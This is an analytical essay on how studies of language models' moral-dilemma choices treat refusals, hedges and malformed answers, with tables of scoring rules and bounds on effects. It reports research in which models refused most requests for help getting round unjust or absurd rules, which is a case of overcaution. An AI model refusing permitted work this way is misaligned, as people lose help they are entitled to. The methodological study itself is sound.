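Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sorted every reply before scoring it. Hung asked eight models about outcomes for themselves, such as shutdown or loss of memory, rather than for victims. The same sorting would work for victim dilemmas. The table shows four of the models.

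| Model | Valid | Refusal | Hedge or deflection | Malformed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 3.6% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Hermes (built on Llama 3.1 70B) | 37.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 54.3% | 5.8% |

A low valid response rate can reflect malformed replies rather than refusals. Hermes had the lowest rate of the eight models, but it hardly ever refused, and Claude refused 14 times as often. More than half of Hermes's replies were malformed, and about a third of all its replies reached the length limit.

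A valid answer can also contain very little information. When Hung asked for the rate at which one outcome trades against another, all of Claude's scored answers and 96% of Gemini's were exactly zero. These zeros may have been a way of declining to trade, but they count as answers.

### The scoring rules in use

A model might face 100 dilemmas and save the woman in 48, save the man in 32 and make no clear choice in 20. The published gender effect would then depend on how the researcher handles the 20 unclear responses.

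| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude as invalid | 60% to 40%, an effect of 0.20 | The 20 would have split like the rest. |
| Count as half for each side | 58% to 42%, an effect of 0.16 | The 20 would have split evenly. |
| Count as neutral | 48% women, 32% men, 20% neutral | All 20 replies express neutrality. |
| Ask again | Depends on the new answers | A repeated question still measures the same thing. |
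| Report as a separate rate | 0.20 among valid answers, with 20% missing | Nothing about the 20 |
| Have another model classify | Depends on what the 20 replies contain | The classifier reads them correctly. |

Researchers often combine these rules. In MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers, but if a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in one wording, they entered a probability of 0.5 for each action. They also published refusal and invalid-answer rates separately. If a model always picks the same action in two of their three wordings and never answers validly in the third, its average probability of picking that action is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. A model that firmly refuses to answer one wording can therefore look undecided even though it never chose the other action.

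To get a full set of answers, Vida and colleagues repeated a whole 13-dilemma session after any invalid reply or blocked prompt. If a model fails on 1% of dilemmas at random, about 12% of its sessions will contain a failure, and if it fails on 5%, about 49% will. The study's rates of invalid sessions therefore can't be compared directly with Takemoto's valid response rates. Vida and colleagues had also set the models to answer deterministically, so an unchanged session would normally fail again in the same way.

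Invalid sessions ranged from 1% in English to 38% in Arabic. These figures must exclude the models that Vida and colleagues dropped, since the three Llama 2 models failed in every session. Some failures had little to do with ethics. For instance, models often answered Korean and Chinese dilemmas with characters from those languages instead of "1" or "2", and Gemini's service blocked many Arabic prompts as dangerous.

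In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) pressed models that didn't choose at first and recorded a refusal only if the model maintained it. Several models initially declined, but only Mistral's refusals appear in the results. The published figures therefore understate how often models refuse when first asked.

*ManagerBench* (2025) counts a missing answer as a mistake because its dilemmas always offer a safe option, so a model that declines has failed to take it. This rule would make no sense for the woman-or-man case, where neither answer is safe.

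Researchers increasingly use another language model to sort the replies. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, used GPT-5.4 to separate help, hard refusals and deflections, and to record whether each reply recognised the moral reasons at stake. The second label distinguishes a bare "no" from a refusal that engages with the question. A single score can lose such differences. The classifier prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) rates replies from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for heavy hedging. On that scale, a hedge that favours the woman and one that favours nobody could both get 50. Classifiers sometimes refuse too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, the judging model declined to classify 0.5% of the responses.

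### Prompts that discourage refusal

Many researchers try to prevent refusals so that there are fewer to score. Scherrer and colleagues did so by adding instructions. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave 19 models Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages. They worded the prompt so that models would choose a side in most cases, then compared the percentage of choices for each side with human data from the Moral Machine website.

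Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, required a yes or no answer and used a set-up meant to minimise refusals. They gave 14 models 27 trolley problems under ten ethical framings and report 3,780 decisions. That is one decision for every combination (14 × 27 × 10), so there were no refusals.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) argues that forcing a model to pick a side conflicts with measuring the views it has. When the researchers gave models propositions from a political questionnaire without insisting on an answer, even the most compliant models gave invalid responses to about a quarter of them. The researchers read 100 invalid responses and found them too varied for a longer list of answer options to capture easily.

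The objection is right about what the forced answers mean, but they are still useful. A forced answer can show which way a model leans in a tie, which matters if someone later builds the model into a system that has to choose. It shouldn't replace the unforced result, because a reader who sees only 3,780 decisions can't tell how many the models would have made without being forced to choose.

### When leaving out refusals is harmless

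Excluding refusals implies an assumption about choices that the model never made. Let $v$ be the valid response rate and $e$ the gender effect among valid answers. Let $m$ be the effect the model would have shown in the remaining dilemmas if it had chosen. The effect over all the dilemmas is then

$$E=v\,e+(1-v)\,m$$

Excluding refusals gives the right result if $m=e$, as expected when refusing is unrelated to the choice the model would have made. Random server failures leave gaps of this kind. Counting refusals as half-votes sets $m$ to zero.

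Suppose a model would save the woman in 50 of 100 dilemmas and the man in the other 50, but refuses to answer 20 of the dilemmas where it would have saved the man. Its valid answers favour women by 50 to 30, an effect of 0.25, although the model has no overall preference.

Nobody can observe $m$, but it must lie between −1 and 1. The effect over all the dilemmas therefore lies somewhere between

$$v\,e-(1-v)\quad\text{and}\quad v\,e+(1-v)$$

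If 60% of valid answers save women, $e$ is 0.20, and the bounds are as follows:

| Valid response rate | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 63%, Claude's rate in Hung's study | −0.24 | 0.49 |

The 80% row matches the earlier example, in which the model saved the woman 48 times and the man 32 times, with 20 answers missing. If it had saved the man in all 20 of those cases, men would lead by 52 to 48. If it had saved the woman in all 20, women would lead by 68 to 32.

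If the effect among valid answers is 0.20, the missing answers could reverse its direction unless the valid response rate is above about 83%. Weaker effects require higher rates. Takemoto reports that Llama 2 had a "mild inclination" to save men over women. If Llama 2's overall valid response rate also applies to the gender dilemmas, the missing answers could reverse that preference unless the effect among valid answers is above about 0.26. For GPT-4, the same threshold is about 0.05.

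These bounds are worst cases, and sampling error widens them. A researcher can narrow them by rewording the same dilemmas so that the model answers, if the new wording doesn't alter the choice. In Bigman and Gray's study, people who supported equal treatment saved women about 88% of the time when forced to choose. If the missing answers leaned as strongly, $m$ would be 0.76, and the effect at an 80% valid response rate would be 0.31 instead of 0.20.

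Refusals can also change which dilemmas an effect is based on. In the age dilemmas that Jin and colleagues used, each accident involves two of three groups: the young, adults and the elderly. If a model refused whenever a child might die, only the dilemmas between adults and the elderly would remain, but the result would still be labeled "age".

### Dropping whole models

A few missing answers can force researchers to discard much of their data if the analysis requires a complete set. Hung's design had 3,000 cells, one for each combination of model, question format, outcome and repetition. Only 158 cells (5.3%) had no score, but the main analysis required a score in every cell, so Hung had to drop Claude, Hermes and Llama, which removed 37.5% of the data. Llama was missing only about five of its 375 scores, calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

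Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the variation between models in how they rank the outcomes depends on the question format. This result covers only the five of the eight models that almost always answered. Hung acknowledges this and notes that the missing answers are not missing at random. Across all eight models, the question about exchange rates got 71.9% valid answers, while one that graded outcomes in words got 92.3%.

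The same selection affects Moral Machine studies. Vida and colleagues dropped five of their 12 models, and Takemoto left out the Llama 2 model that almost never chose an option. Claims about how language models resolve these dilemmas therefore apply only to the models that answered them.

Researchers can also drop questions that models often refuse. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, refusals made up 4.30% of the trials and occurred overwhelmingly in two dilemmas about veterinary care. The researchers excluded those two dilemmas from the main comparison and analysed them separately, which kept the other 18 comparable across models. The largest biases towards "yes" or "no" occurred in models that refused less than 1% of the time, so a low refusal rate did not guarantee unbiased answers.

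### Three views of a refusal

When a model replies "I can't choose between human lives", the reply can be read as a failed measurement, a moral answer or a trained phrase. If it is a failed measurement, the data point is missing, and it is appropriate to report bounds on the results. If it is a moral answer, it counts as data and belongs in its own response category. If it is a trained phrase, its frequency reflects the developer's training, and the model's preferences between victims remain unknown.

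These views make different predictions, which researchers can test:

| Test | Failed measurement | Moral answer | Trained manner of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare refusal rates by attribute | Similar for all attributes | Higher for gender or status than for number of victims | Higher wherever sensitive words appear |
| Reword the question about the same accident | Fewer refusals in an easier format | Little change | May change a lot |
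| Offer a draw or "ignore gender" as an answer | Little change | Most refusals become that answer | Refusals may continue |
| Ask a factual question about the same accident | Fails again if the fault is technical | Answers it | Answers it unless a word sets off a refusal |

A single row is not enough to establish why a model refused. A model might refuse gender dilemmas because they require ranking men against women, or because the words "man" and "woman" in a question about death trigger a stock reply. One way to tell these apart is to put three women on one side and one man on the other. A model that refuses only to choose by gender could save the three because there are more of them, whereas a model reacting to the words would probably refuse again.

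Technical failure accounts for some of the highest rates of missing answers. In *ManagerBench*, a version of Gemini with limits on its thinking failed to give an "A" or "B" in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% for ordinary Gemini. The researchers think the limits were probably responsible. Hermes's cut-off replies are also technical failures.

Some evidence supports treating refusals as moral answers. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused some moral decisions but almost never refused factual questions about the same kind of scene, such as how many characters there were. The model was apparently reacting to the request to decide. But on dilemmas that varied one feature, it refused 1.06% of the time when they were presented as text and 0.51% when they were presented as images. On dilemmas that combined features,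 the rates were 0.55% for text and 0.06% for images. A principled objection to choosing between victims shouldn't weaken when the dilemma is presented as an image.

More of the evidence points to trained phrasing. In the sample of invalid responses from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 95% stressed that the model was unable to express an opinion, typically with words such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Such wording describes the model and would fit a question on any topic.

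The style of a refusal also depends on who made the model and when. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests directly more often than other models did, while Claude models tended to explain why they refused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason for 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its refusals. The models that mostly gave no reason were older, and the researchers suggest that cruder safety training could explain this. A model may have learned to attach an ethical reason to its refusals as a stock phrase, so the reason doesn't prove that the refusal is a moral answer.

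Pattison and Manuali tested whether models' refusals depend on the reasons for refusing. They asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but usually still declined to help. Pattison and Manuali conclude that refusal is disconnected from moral reasoning. This is plausible, though someone can see what is wrong with a rule and still think it wrong to break it. The result also may not apply to victim dilemmas, because asking for help getting round a rule is different from asking who should die.

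In Neuman and colleagues' study, Mistral declined to choose in both trolley problems and in a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody's life is at stake. It did choose when a lifeboat had room for eight of nine people, and left an elderly grandmother behind. Neuman and colleagues describe the refusals as preserving the stance of an assistant that doesn't act for itself. This fits the pattern better than a moral objection to deciding who dies, though it rests on only a handful of replies.

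Training doesn't necessarily disqualify refusals as moral answers, since people also learn their principles from others. A developer could train a model not to rank people by gender, and the resulting refusals would be both trained and moral in content. To judge such refusals, we need to know whether they stay tied to gender when the wording, format and language change. Takemoto's rates combine all the dilemmas, so they can't be used to test this.

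The present evidence doesn't support counting refusals in general as choices for equal treatment, because many look like stock phrases and some are only formatting errors. Refusals also don't show that a model is unbiased, since models that often decline can still strongly favor one side when forced to choose. It is more reasonable to count a reply as a moral answer if it explicitly says gender shouldn't matter, particularly if the model repeats it when the question is reworded.

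### The people who didn't answer

Models can refuse in writing, but the human data in these comparisons contain only completed choices. Recent work such as *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) still uses the Moral Machine's choices as a reference, although the human valid response rate is unknown.

Excluding models' refusals leaves only completed choices on both sides, but this may not make the comparison fair, because answers go missing differently for people and models. A person who objects and leaves answers no later dilemmas, while a model that refuses one dilemma still answers the next. Visitors who stayed may have been more comfortable ranking victims than those who left.

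Many people dropped out before the end in the human data that Ding and colleagues used. The votes come from the website *Absurd Trolley Problems*, which takes visitors through a series of numbered levels. The first level has about 15.3 million votes and the last has 6.9 million. Most of those who stopped were probably bored or busy, but some may have objected, and the totals don't distinguish between them.

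At the last level, 72% of voters chose to pull the lever. If they had all voted at the first level too, the share among all first-level voters could be anywhere from 33% to 87%. The calculation is the same as for a model with a valid response rate of 45%. Calculating such bounds for the Moral Machine would require knowing how many people left because of the question.

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same answer options, including a way to decline, and score both by the same rule. Refusals in surveys about health care priorities suggest that some people would decline.

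### What a study should report

Readers can apply their own scoring rule only if a study publishes counts for each attribute, before any exclusions. For 1,000 gender dilemmas, an invented set of results might look like this:

| Reply | Count |
|---|---|
| Saves the woman | 480 |
| Saves the man | 320 |
| Flat refusal | 90 |
| Hedge without a lean | 30 |
| Hedge leaning towards the woman | 24 |
| Hedge leaning towards the man | 6 |
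| Call for equal treatment | 20 |
| Way out of the dilemma | 10 |
| Unreadable reply | 20 |

Counting only clear choices gives an effect of 0.20, with bounds from −0.04 to 0.36. Counting the 30 leaning hedges as choices too gives 0.21, with bounds from about 0.01 to 0.35. The lower bound is then above zero, which is enough to establish that the model favours women overall. Also treating the 20 calls for equal treatment as answers in their own right, rather than as missing replies, narrows the bounds to between 0.03 and 0.33.

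The researchers should report these counts separately for each order of the options and each wording, so that readers can see whether refusals depend on either. They should also state how often they asked again, and publish the first replies along with the later ones. If the prompt discouraged refusals, a smaller run without that pressure would show how much difference it made.

If another model sorted the replies, readers need its instructions, the number of replies it couldn't classify, and the results of a human check on a sample. Any model the researchers dropped should stay in the table with its counts, even if it never made a choice. Hung kept the raw text of every reply, which is the best safeguard because readers who disagree with the categories can sort the replies again.
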